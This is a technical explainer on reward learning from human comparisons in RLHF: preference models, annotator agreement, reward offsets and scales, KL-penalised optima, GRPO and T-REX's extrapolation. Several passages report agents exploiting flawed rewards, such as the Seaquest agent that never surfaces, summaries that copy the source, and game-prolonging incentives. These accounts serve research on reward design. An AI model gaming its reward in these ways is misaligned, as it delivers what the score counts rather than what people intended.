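Instructions can limit the problem, and Christiano and colleagues told people in considerable detail how to score the robot tasks. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, staying at a middling distance throughout the clip was better than being near for part of it and far for the rest. A sum of rewards over steps fits this rule only if the penalty grows faster than the distance. For the hopper, movement to the right came first, and height only broke ties. A single number can only approximate this priority, by giving movement a much larger weight.

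People also can't judge what they can't see. The standard rewards for these robots penalize large forces at the joints, which a video doesn't show, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the task. Brown and colleagues kept the penalty in their robot experiments as a hand-written term alongside the learned reward. In Qbert, human labels on short clips didn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but the program's labels did. Over 1,000 steps, however, the reward learned from people still tracked the game's score well.

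### Do people judge the reward or the decisions?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that summed reward is the wrong quantity for modeling preferences, even those of careful annotators. In one of their examples, two clips show a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. In the second, the car has not hit anything yet, but a bad crash is unavoidable. The second clip has the higher summed reward because only the first contains a penalty, yet most people would probably prefer the first.

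They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, then

regret(clip) = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)],

where R(clip) is the summed reward and V is the return that the best policy could still get from a given situation. The choice formula stays the same except that minus the regret takes the place of the return, so the clip with the lower regret is more likely to win.

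Suppose every step in a maze has a reward of −1 and the exit is five steps from the start, so V(start) is −5. One clip shows two steps from the start towards the exit, and the other shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so Bradley–Terry predicts an even split. After the two good steps the exit is three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After the two bad steps it is seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

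Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a small grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Policies trained on rewards learned with the regret model also tended to be better. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited supply of regret-based answers identifies a reward with the right optimal policies. Answers based on summed reward do not guarantee this if people never make errors, if trajectories can differ in length, or if the clips are only one step long.

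The regret model also makes demanding assumptions about annotators. They must be able to recognise good play, which a novice at Qbert may not be able to do. They must also prefer a good decision to a lucky one, and so mark down a player who buys a lottery ticket even if it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

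By that reasoning, the 2017 Atari instructions pushed contractors towards judging outcomes, since they had to consider only what happened in the clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores changing how people answer so that their answers fit the assumed model. This is appealing in practice because summing rewards is easy, whereas a regret model needs the value of optimal play, which changes every time the reward model does.

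*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge regret but researchers fit the usual model anyway. The network then learns each move's advantage, which is zero for the best move available and more negative the worse the move is. A policy that maximises the sum of exact advantages therefore still plays perfectly. It may even learn faster, because it gets feedback on each move immediately rather than only when points are scored.

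This could explain part of the success in Enduro, where contractors rewarded a car for approaching others before it had earned anything. It explains the failure in Breakout less well, because dropping the ball has high regret and annotators who judged regret accurately would have penalised it.

The objection matters much less for language models. Knox and colleagues show that the two models make the same predictions if both clips start from the same situation, actions have predictable results and the clips run to the end of the episode. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions in the bandit set-up, where adding a token has only one possible result and the episode ends with the response. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports a 2024 result that the main method of training language models on human feedback follows from either model. The models'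 predictions would differ again in a long conversation, where a reply can be valuable because of what happens later. Whole Atari games, like those ranked for T-REX, also start from the same situation and run to the end, so the predictions differ only to the extent that chance affects the results of actions.

### Agreement about text, and the copied summaries

Text has no true score, so researchers can only measure how often people agree. For each task, Ziegler and colleagues had two members of their own team answer 100 questions that five annotators had each answered. Each question asked for the best of four texts. Other figures in the table come from choices between two summaries or, for InstructGPT, from rankings of several responses.

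| Task | Chance | Annotators with each other | Annotators with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful continuations | 25% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 25% | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | 50% | 72% | 73% | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues, one set of model summaries | 50% | – | 77% | 73% |
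| Ouyang and colleagues, training contractors | 50% | 73% | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, other contractors | 50% | 77% | – | – |

The paper by Ziegler and colleagues is inconsistent about what its agreement rates of 38% and 46% measure. The main text gives them as agreement between researchers and annotators, but the more detailed table in the appendix gives them as agreement among annotators. The appendix is probably right. If so, annotators agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own, although the margins of error are wide.

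That standard seems to have been copying. The model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers told annotators to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. In a check of 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, the researchers found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

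But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because annotators also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many annotators mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is quick. The reward model then learned their shortcut. People from the same pool judged the finished models, and they preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They applied the same shortcut, so their evaluation could not reveal the fault.

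Random mistakes partly cancel out as the data grow, but the formula cannot distinguish a shortcut that most annotators share from a preference.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with their annotators. They trained annotators on examples with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Annotators also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. On one set of comparisons, annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best on the easiest. When researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, either because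 they noticed things they had overlooked or because they settled on a common standard.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of its own contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new group, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. A reward model predicted a familiar contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. But all the contractors came from the same suppliers, and they had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted.

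### Why 46% and 72% are hard to compare

Much of the rise in agreement from 46% to 72% comes from the change in the number of options, not from an improvement in quality. The four texts in the earlier example have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Two people who both choose according to Luce's rule pick the same favourite 44% of the time. If the same people compare the same texts two at a time, they agree on 65% of the pairs on average.

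Chance agreement also differs, at 25% with four options and 50% with two, so the fairest comparison is within each study. Annotators matched the level of agreement among the researchers in Stiennon et al. but fell far short of it in Ziegler et al.

We also can't tell from an agreement rate why annotators disagree. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better of two summaries 83% of the time. Two annotators will then agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, the rate that Stiennon and colleagues observed. On the same assumption, the majority of three annotators should agree with a researcher of similar accuracy about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%, up from 72% for single annotators.

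So the figures could come from honest people who make random mistakes. They would fit equally well if 83% of people really prefer one summary and 17% prefer the other. Asking the same person the same question twice could distinguish these explanations, because tastes should mostly stay the same while mistakes would vary.

### Pooling people who want different things

The difference matters because averaging removes mistakes, but when tastes differ it can put first a reply that most annotators rank second. Suppose a request for criticism gets three replies, one blunt, one tactful and one evasive. 60% of annotators rank them blunt, tactful, evasive, and the other 40% rank them tactful, evasive, blunt. Nobody makes any mistakes, and every pair comes up equally often. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to the pooled answers gives about 1.5 to the tactful reply, 1.2 to the blunt one and 0 to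 the evasive one.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first reply | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt against tactful | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt against evasive | 60% | 78% |
| Tactful against evasive | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers the blunt reply to each of the others, yet the tactful reply gets the highest reward. At the best fit, the loss's upward and downward pushes on each reply's reward cancel, which happens when the reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The reply with the most total wins therefore gets the highest reward. The tactful reply's shares add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 wins, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the blunt reply and 0.4 for the evasive one.

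Counting wins in this way is a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning follows this rule whenever something that affects people's answers, such as differing aims or instructions, is hidden from the model. InstructGPT had differing instructions as well as differing aims. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

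In the example, the tactful reply is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, whereas a majority vote would ignore the 40% entirely. But this result depends on which other replies happen to be in the data. Without the evasive reply, the blunt one would win by 60% to 40%. The single number also doesn't show that people disagreed, so a reply that everyone finds acceptable can get the same reward as one that half love and half hate.

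Siththaranjan and co-authors propose training the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each response rather than a single score. A wide spread is a sign that a hidden factor, such as a difference in aims, affects the annotators' choices. Detecting such a difference does not settle whose aims should count. Stiennon and colleagues write that, for tasks where people disagree about what is good, the annotators should include members of the groups the model will affect. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not "human values" in general.

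None of this arises in T-REX's crowd experiment, although it also pooled answers from many people. All the workers were trying to judge how well someone had played, and their answers could be checked against the game's score, so a majority vote mainly removes mistakes. Language-model training has many prompts and few judgements of each, so the pooling mostly happens inside the network, which tends to give similar scores to similar responses regardless of who judged them.

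### Ratings, ties and strength of preference

Ratings can carry more information than comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues tried a scale from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their system. But annotators changed their standards as they got used to the changing model's output, so an 8 late in training did not mean the same as an 8 early on. Quality control was also harder, because if most of the scores were 7 or 8, a careless annotator could pass the checks by always answering in that range. Comparisons avoid the drift because the annotator judges both texts at the same time, by the same standard.

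The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, so each system needs a rule for handling ties. The Atari systems of 2017 and 2018 count a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the clips' predicted returns together. T-REX's crowd experiment dropped tied votes, so those pairs had no effect on the reward. Christiano and colleagues consider ties informative as long as they are not too common, but they become too common in Montezuma's Revenge.

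Forcing a choice between nearly equal clips can also produce labels that a reward model never learns to predict, as happened in Enduro. Points accumulate continuously in that game, so the labelling program often chose one of two almost identical clips because of a single point. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model's loss stayed at more than four times the lowest value possible given the share of ties, the worst fit of any game. Yet the model did learn to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent played well. Errors on pairs that hardly differ do little harm, so overall accuracy can understate a reward model's usefulness.

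Stiennon and colleagues did record something close to strength of preference. Their annotators marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The loss used only which summary they chose, but the researchers also tried filtering the training data by confidence. Low-confidence answers were less useful than confident ones, yet leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the others didn't help either.

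## What do the zero point and the size of a learned reward mean?

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding the same constant to both clips' returns doesn't change the predictions, so human comparisons can't determine that constant. Multiplying both returns by a positive factor makes the predictions more or less confident but doesn't change which clip people are predicted to choose. Whether either change affects the trained policy depends on the task and on what else is rewarded or penalised during training.

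A language-model reward model usually has an explicit offset in its last layer. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) writes this layer as a weighted sum of the features the network computes for a response, plus a constant called the bias. Both responses in a pair get the same bias, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, and the comparisons never raise or lower it.

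### Offsets and the length of a game

Suppose one policy scores 10 points in a game of 200 steps, and another scores nothing in 1,000 steps. Adding 0.02 to the reward at every step raises the first policy's return to 14 and the second's to 20, so an agent trained on this reward would learn to survive without scoring. Comparisons of 25-step clips can't reveal the problem, because the offset adds 0.5 to every clip's total reward. A negative offset can favor losing quickly. At −0.02 a step, a policy that scores 10 points in 1,000 steps has a return of −10, while one that loses after 50 steps without scoring has a return of −1.

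Comparisons between clips of unequal length carry information about the offset, because a constant added to the reward at every step adds more to the longer clip's total. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues used clips of equal length in every Atari game except Enduro, where they compared whole recordings. Using unequal lengths isn't necessarily an improvement, because if the better games also last longer, a reward model can fit the ranking by giving every step the same positive reward, whatever happens in it.

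The Atari systems of 2017 and 2018 avoided the problem by hiding the ends of games from the agent. When a game ended, the emulator started a new one, and the agent learned as if from one continuous episode. Every policy then plays for the same number of steps, so an offset in the reward adds the same amount to each policy's total. With a discount factor of 0.99, an offset of 0.02 per step adds 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 to the value of every situation, so the agent's decisions stay the same.

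Christiano and colleagues give a different reason for hiding the endings: endings leak information about the task. A robot whose episode stops when it falls over can learn that falling matters even if no annotator says so. For the robots, they replaced the ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In Atari, the labelling program counted a penalty at the end of each game except in Pong. The human contractors were told to treat a visible death as definitely bad, but to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip began. This puts a clip where nothing happens in the middle of the range instead of at the bottom.

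Hiding the endings caused a problem in Seaquest, where the submarine has to surface for air. In the ordinary game, an agent that runs out of air forfeits all the points it could have scored later. With endings hidden, it takes a fixed penalty and carries on in a new game. Ibarz and colleagues found that the penalty was too small, because an agent that never surfaced gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than it lost from the penalty. The comparisons also didn't convey how much more the game rewards collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than shooting.

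### T-REX's sigmoid

Before passing the learned reward to PPO, Brown and colleagues put it through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to reduce what they call reward scaling issues in the Atari games. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This limits the size of the reward, but it also puts the zero point below every possible reward, so the agent receives a positive reward even for its worst step.

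The formula implies an incentive to prolong the game, which the paper does not discuss. If steps earn 0.5 on average and the discount factor is 0.99, playing indefinitely gives a discounted return of 50, while ending the game gives 0. The incentive depends on the agent noticing when a game ends, and the paper does not report hiding the endings from the agent.

The result in Pong fits this inference, since the learned reward favoured longer games that produced no clear win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the poor demonstrations. They may well be right, but a run without the sigmoid would separate the two explanations, and they don't report one. In Breakout or BeamRider, a bonus for survival would probably have helped, since a player has to stay alive to score.

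The sigmoid also makes the gap between rewards depend on the undetermined offset. It maps raw rewards of 0 and 1 to 0.50 and 0.73. If we first add an offset of 5, which no comparison of equal-length clips could detect, the results are 0.9933 and 0.9975, and the gap between a dull step and a good one is about 55 times smaller.

Squashing the learned reward with a sigmoid can change which of two clips scores higher. The reward model learns to predict preferences from sums of raw rewards, but the agent maximises sums of squashed ones. A clip with raw rewards of 6 and 0 beats a clip with 2 and 2, by 6 to 4. After the sigmoid, the first clip has a return of 1.50 and the second 1.76. The squashed reward favours steady moderate progress over a single very good moment, although the annotators may have ranked the clips the other way.

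### What the KL penalty does with the reward

A language model gets one score for its whole response, so an offset adds the same amount to short and long responses and gives the model no incentive to keep writing. With the KL penalty, we can calculate exactly how an offset or a change of scale affects the best policy.

Take a single prompt. The policy should choose its probabilities π(y) to maximise

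Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)],

where the sums run over all possible responses. Define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π\*(y)/ρ(y)] + β log Z. Put this into the first expression and the terms with ρ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π\*(y)].

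The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, or, with the prompt written back in,

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The optimum keeps the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. (Solving the same formula for the reward is the starting point of direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model.)

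Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rewards | β | Best policy | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.92 |

Adding 5 to every reward multiplies each term and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since each prompt has its own Z. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, because only the ratio r/β appears. A value of β therefore means little unless one also knows the scale of the reward.

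Ziegler and colleagues state this optimum without deriving it. They used it to check their training on a known reward, the score from the classifier of positive reviews. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the best achievable reward. After training on two million continuations, as in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. A real run may therefore stop well short of the optimum.

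They also found that runs with the same β but different random starting points could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they set a target for this distance and let β vary. At each update, β rose by up to 2% if the KL divergence was above its target and fell by up to 2% if it was below. This makes the scale of the reward almost irrelevant. If all the rewards doubled, the policy would start to drift too far, and β would rise until it had doubled too, which takes about 35 updates at the maximum rate.

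The scale also mattered in the Atari and robot systems, because the learned reward was rarely used alone. Christiano and colleagues combined it with a fixed bonus for varied behaviour, and they note that they could have adjusted this bonus and the learning rate instead of rescaling the reward. Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent to value the expert's move above any other by a margin of 1. Brown and colleagues added a penalty for large joint forces to the robots' learned reward. Doubling the learned reward in any of these systems would halve the relative weight of the other term, as it does with the KL penalty.

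Ibarz and colleagues chose their reward scale by trial and error, and report that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. They also tried two algorithms that model the whole distribution of future returns. One of these should have reduced the sensitivity, but they could not get either to train stably.

### Is the scale arbitrary?

Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both call the scale of the learned reward arbitrary, because the reward model learns only from comparisons. This is true if the comparisons contain no errors, since a program that always picks the clip with more points makes the same choices when every point counts double.

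When annotators sometimes disagree, the rate at which they do so fixes the scale of the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% preference for one option means its reward is higher by 1, so doubling the rewards would make the prediction wrong. The gap between two rewards therefore measures agreement among annotators, which can be a poor guide to how much better one option is. Suppose two answers to a medical question differ only in a spelling mistake, and 99% of annotators choose the correctly spelled one. The gap is 4.6. If two other answers differ in the dose they recommend, and only 60% of annotators choose the safe one over the dangerous one, the gap is 0.4, although this difference matters far more.

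When all annotators agree on a comparison, the data don't limit how large the gap between the two rewards can grow. The loss always pushes the rewards further apart, though its gradient with respect to the gap shrinks from a magnitude of 0.007 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The final gap therefore depends partly on the engineers' settings, including when training stops and any penalty for large weights or outputs.

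The Atari systems' assumption that 10% of answers are random also affects the reward's size. For a pair on which 90% of answers agree, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.2, and the adjusted formula gives 2.8 because it attributes some of the disagreement to random answers. At 95% agreement, the plain formula gives 2.9, while the adjusted formula pushes the gap up without limit.

Ibarz and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of game rewards. Comparing a clip with a reward of 10 to one with a reward of 11 produces the same label as comparing it to one with a reward of 100. To learn the difference, they write, the reward model has to "chance upon" pairs of clips that link the two through intermediate rewards.

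In Atari, rewards add up along a clip, so annotators can compare one large event with several small ones. If a clip with one prize beats a clip with three bricks but loses to one with five, the prize is worth between three and five bricks. This inference doesn't depend on annotators making mistakes. But a 1.7-second clip seldom has room for many events. A language-model response has a single score, so this method doesn't work there.

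The other kind of link goes through items of intermediate quality. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each reward gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2, even if nobody compared those two or everyone who did chose A. This also works for text, provided that the data contain responses of intermediate quality and the Bradley–Terry formula accurately describes how people choose.

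One could instead train the reward model on the margin by which the chosen response is better. Xie and colleagues tested two loss functions, one that builds the margin into the comparison and one that weights each pair by its margin. They trained two small language models as reward models on 80,000 comparisons and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set. With the margin built in, average accuracy fell by about one percentage point on both models. With margins as weights, it rose by 0.3 points on one and fell by 0.4 on the other. Xie and colleagues suggest that the margins were noisy and that the reward models overfitted to them. Better margins might still help, but the results fit the earlier finding that people give relative judgements more reliably than amounts.

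### When does the size matter?

The size of the reward doesn't matter in one common use of a reward model, where a language model writes several responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Xie and colleagues test reward models this way with up to 402 responses per prompt. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which response is kept, but it can alter what a policy learns from them.

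| Change to the scores for one prompt | Predicted preferences | Highest-scoring response | Best policy under a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Same | Same | Same |
| Double them | More confident | Same | Further from the reference model |
| Stretch them unevenly, keeping the order | Different | Same | Different |

Joar Skalse and co-authors worked out a general theory of this kind in 2023. For each source of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, they describe the set of reward functions that fit the data equally well. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the set leads to the same result in the intended use.

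Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton argued in 2025 that a reward model only has to get the order right, a property they call order consistency. If so, an ordinary classifier trained to recognise preferred responses could replace the Bradley–Terry model. The table supports their claim when the reward is used to pick the best of several responses. In training with a KL penalty, the order shows which responses should become more likely but not by how much. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as 0, 1 and 2, but in the example above with β = 1, the first set gives the third response a probability of over 99.9% and the second gives it 53%.

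### How each system sets the zero and the size

Every system described so far adjusts the reward model's output before training a policy on it. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent example, a Chinese chatbot trained with 221,866 comparisons.

| System | Where the zero is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Average reward | Standard deviation of 0.05 |
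| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Average reward | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Average over the labelled clips | Standard deviation of 0.05 |
| Brown and colleagues, Atari | Below every step | Between 0 and 1 |
| Brown and colleagues, robots | No shift reported | Each network's output divided by its standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Average response of the reference model | Standard deviation of 1 |
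| Stiennon and colleagues | Average human-written summary | No rescaling reported |
| InstructGPT | Average response written by contractors | No rescaling reported |
| Hou and colleagues | One reference response to the same prompt | No rescaling, but a penalty on large scores |

Some of these choices solve practical problems. In the ensembles, researchers rescaled each network separately before averaging so that the network with the largest outputs wouldn't dominate. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model up to 19 times during a run, each time with a new random last layer. Without a common scale, the balance between reward and KL penalty could have jumped each time. Ibarz and colleagues likewise rescaled their reward model every 100,000 steps.

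The size of a learned reward reflects only how strongly annotators agree, and rescaling to a fixed standard deviation discards that information. For example, the raw scores might have a standard deviation of 2 on a summarization task where annotators agree strongly about quality, and 0.2 on another task where they hardly agree. Rescaling both to a standard deviation of 1 halves the first set of scores and multiplies the second by five. With the same β, the policy then moves as far from the reference model for a weak and perhaps accidental preference as for a clear one.

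Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so they keep their meaning. In the summarisation work and InstructGPT, the constant is chosen so that the human-written examples average 0. A policy that averages above 0 is therefore better than the people who wrote the examples, by the reward model's estimate. However, that estimate averages over prompts, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores for different prompts should line up.

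### A fixed score and a reversed sign

The zero point matters, even for a language model, when a system mixes learned scores with a number that a person has chosen. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to cut each text at a natural place before showing it to annotators. A story continuation had to contain a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, and a summary had to contain a line break between its 55th and 75th. During training, any text that broke this rule got a score of −1, regardless of the reward model's output.

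An offset no longer cancels here, because it shifts the learned scores but not the fixed score of −1 for malformed text. For news summaries, β was 0.1 and an average well-formed summary scores 0, so at the optimum, the fixed score multiplies the odds in favour of the well-formed text by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If all the learned scores were 2 lower, the reward model would fit the comparisons equally well, but the average summary would score −2 and the malformed text would still score −1. The same factor would then favour the malformed text.

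With the average set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, the −1 penalty was one standard deviation below the reference model's typical score. This is fairly mild. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 16% of the reference model's own responses would score lower. The penalty becomes harsher as training raises the policy's scores, because a policy whose responses typically score 2 would drop three standard deviations to −1.

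The sign of the reward matters even more than its zero point or size, and normalisation doesn't protect against a sign error, because a reward with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 keeps both when multiplied by −1. A bug reversed the sign in the run, described earlier, that trained a model to write sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues explain that reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. In effect, training pushed the model towards probabilities proportional to ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β). For the three responses in the example above, these probabilities are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04, so the response that people liked least becomes the most common.

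The researchers noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest letting any annotator halt a training run that has gone wrong, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

### Every prompt has its own zero

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave an undetermined offset in each prompt's scores. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can remove only one of these offsets, and the rest depend on how the network generalises. Hou and colleagues found that their reward model's scores differed widely between tasks such as creative writing, mathematics and role play, and also between prompts within a task. They conclude that a high score doesn't show that a response is good unless one takes the prompt into account.

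These offsets don't change the optimum, but they can make it harder to reach. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, or lower it if the reward is negative. If two responses to a prompt score 5 and 6, the updates push both up, and if they score −3 and −2, the updates push both down. The part common to both scores averages out over enough samples, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, but it adds noise to a single batch. PPO's value function can learn to predict each prompt's typical score, which is then subtracted, but its predictions are imperfect at first.

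Hou and colleagues remove the offset. Before training, they generate one reference response to each prompt, and during training they subtract its score from the score of the policy's response. The policy's first responses are about as good as the reference responses, so the differences begin near zero. With this change, they needed no other normalisation. On their 32-billion-parameter model, the reward rose similarly with and without the subtraction, but they report a steadier start with it. They also write that the KL divergence rose much less without the subtraction. They present this as expected, which is odd in an argument for subtracting and may be a slip.

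They also added the sum of the squares of the two scores in each pair to the reward model's loss, because the scores had been fluctuating during training. Ibarz and colleagues had used a similar penalty on the rewards in Atari. For a given gap between the two scores, the sum of squares is smallest when one is as far above zero as the other is below it. The penalty thus gives each pair its own zero point, halfway between the two responses, even if both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are poor.

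The same penalty keeps the gap from growing without limit when the answers are unanimous. If a pair's scores could move freely, the gap would settle at 1.6 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and at 3.4 with a weight of 0.01. The chosen weight then determines the size of the reward for such pairs.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and co-authors at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes both the offset and the scale of each prompt's scores. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The average takes the place of PPO's value function. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9.

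Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0 become the same four numbers, so GRPO treats a trivial difference between responses as if it were a large one. In 2025, Zichen Liu and co-authors raised a related objection for tasks with right and wrong answers: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. If one of eight answers is correct and correct answers score 1, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the signal. If four of eight are correct, it doubles the signal. Liu and co-authors proposed subtracting the average without dividing.

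Another option, which Jiayi Fu and co-authors proposed in 2025, is to apply a sigmoid to the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score. The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response would beat the reference. Because it never exceeds 1, raising the difference from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable. Unlike T-REX's sigmoid, which was applied at every step of a game to a raw score with an arbitrary zero, this one is applied once per response to a difference in which the offset cancels, so it creates no incentive to prolong the response.

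### Gaps that are too small to learn from

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be almost useless for training. If the three responses in the earlier example have rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to two decimal places, the same as the reference model.

Noam Razin and co-authors proved a general version of this in 2025. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that a policy is likely to write, training is extremely slow, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores out can produce a better policy in the same time. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model can fail for another if it gives that model's responses nearly equal scores.

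Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve this if the spread is small for some prompts and large for others. Hou and colleagues have the model write several responses to each prompt and discard the prompt if the variance of the scores is below a threshold. GRPO instead magnifies the small differences. Discarding makes sense if the responses really are equally good, and magnifying does if the small score differences reflect real differences in quality, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

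Xie and colleagues give a reason to think reward models understate subtle differences. The size of a training update under the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the prediction error, 1 − P, as it should, but also on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. A polite refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations, so that pair produces a large update. Two programs that differ in one faulty line have similar representations, so they produce a small update even when the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and produced the smallest updates.

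NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between responses, divided by the distance between the two responses in that pair. This changes which pairs most influence the reward gaps. Despite its name, NormBT does not normalise the reward model's output, and it still leaves the offset undetermined.

In four tests with two small models and two data sets, NormBT raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points. NormBT has to keep a running average of the distance, because the representations grow or shrink as the network trains. Without the running average, accuracy in one test fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% reached with the ordinary loss.

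In the same test, Xie and colleagues tried a 2025 method by Hong and co-authors that limits the size of the rewards themselves by penalising each batch of scores whose sum is far from zero. Its average accuracy was 72.2%, practically the same as with the ordinary loss, compared with 73.6% for NormBT.

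## Can the learned reward be trusted beyond the behaviour that people ranked?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while an agent trains. Two years later, Brown and colleagues collected all the rankings for T-REX before its agents started training and never corrected the learned reward. In most games, the agents still beat the best play in the ranking. So a learned reward is sometimes reliable far beyond the behaviour people judged, but it can also fail badly there.

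### T-REX's predictions for better games

Brown and colleagues tested extrapolation by taking recordings of widely varying quality, including some much better than the best demonstration, and plotting the reward model's predicted return for each against its true score. In BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the predictions tracked the score well past the range of the demonstrations. The match was weaker in Pong, Qbert and Hero, and for the simulated ant, which later fell far short of its best demonstration.

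The researchers think the large number of ranked pairs keeps the reward model from overfitting, because a reward based on a quirk of one recording would put many other pairs in the wrong order.

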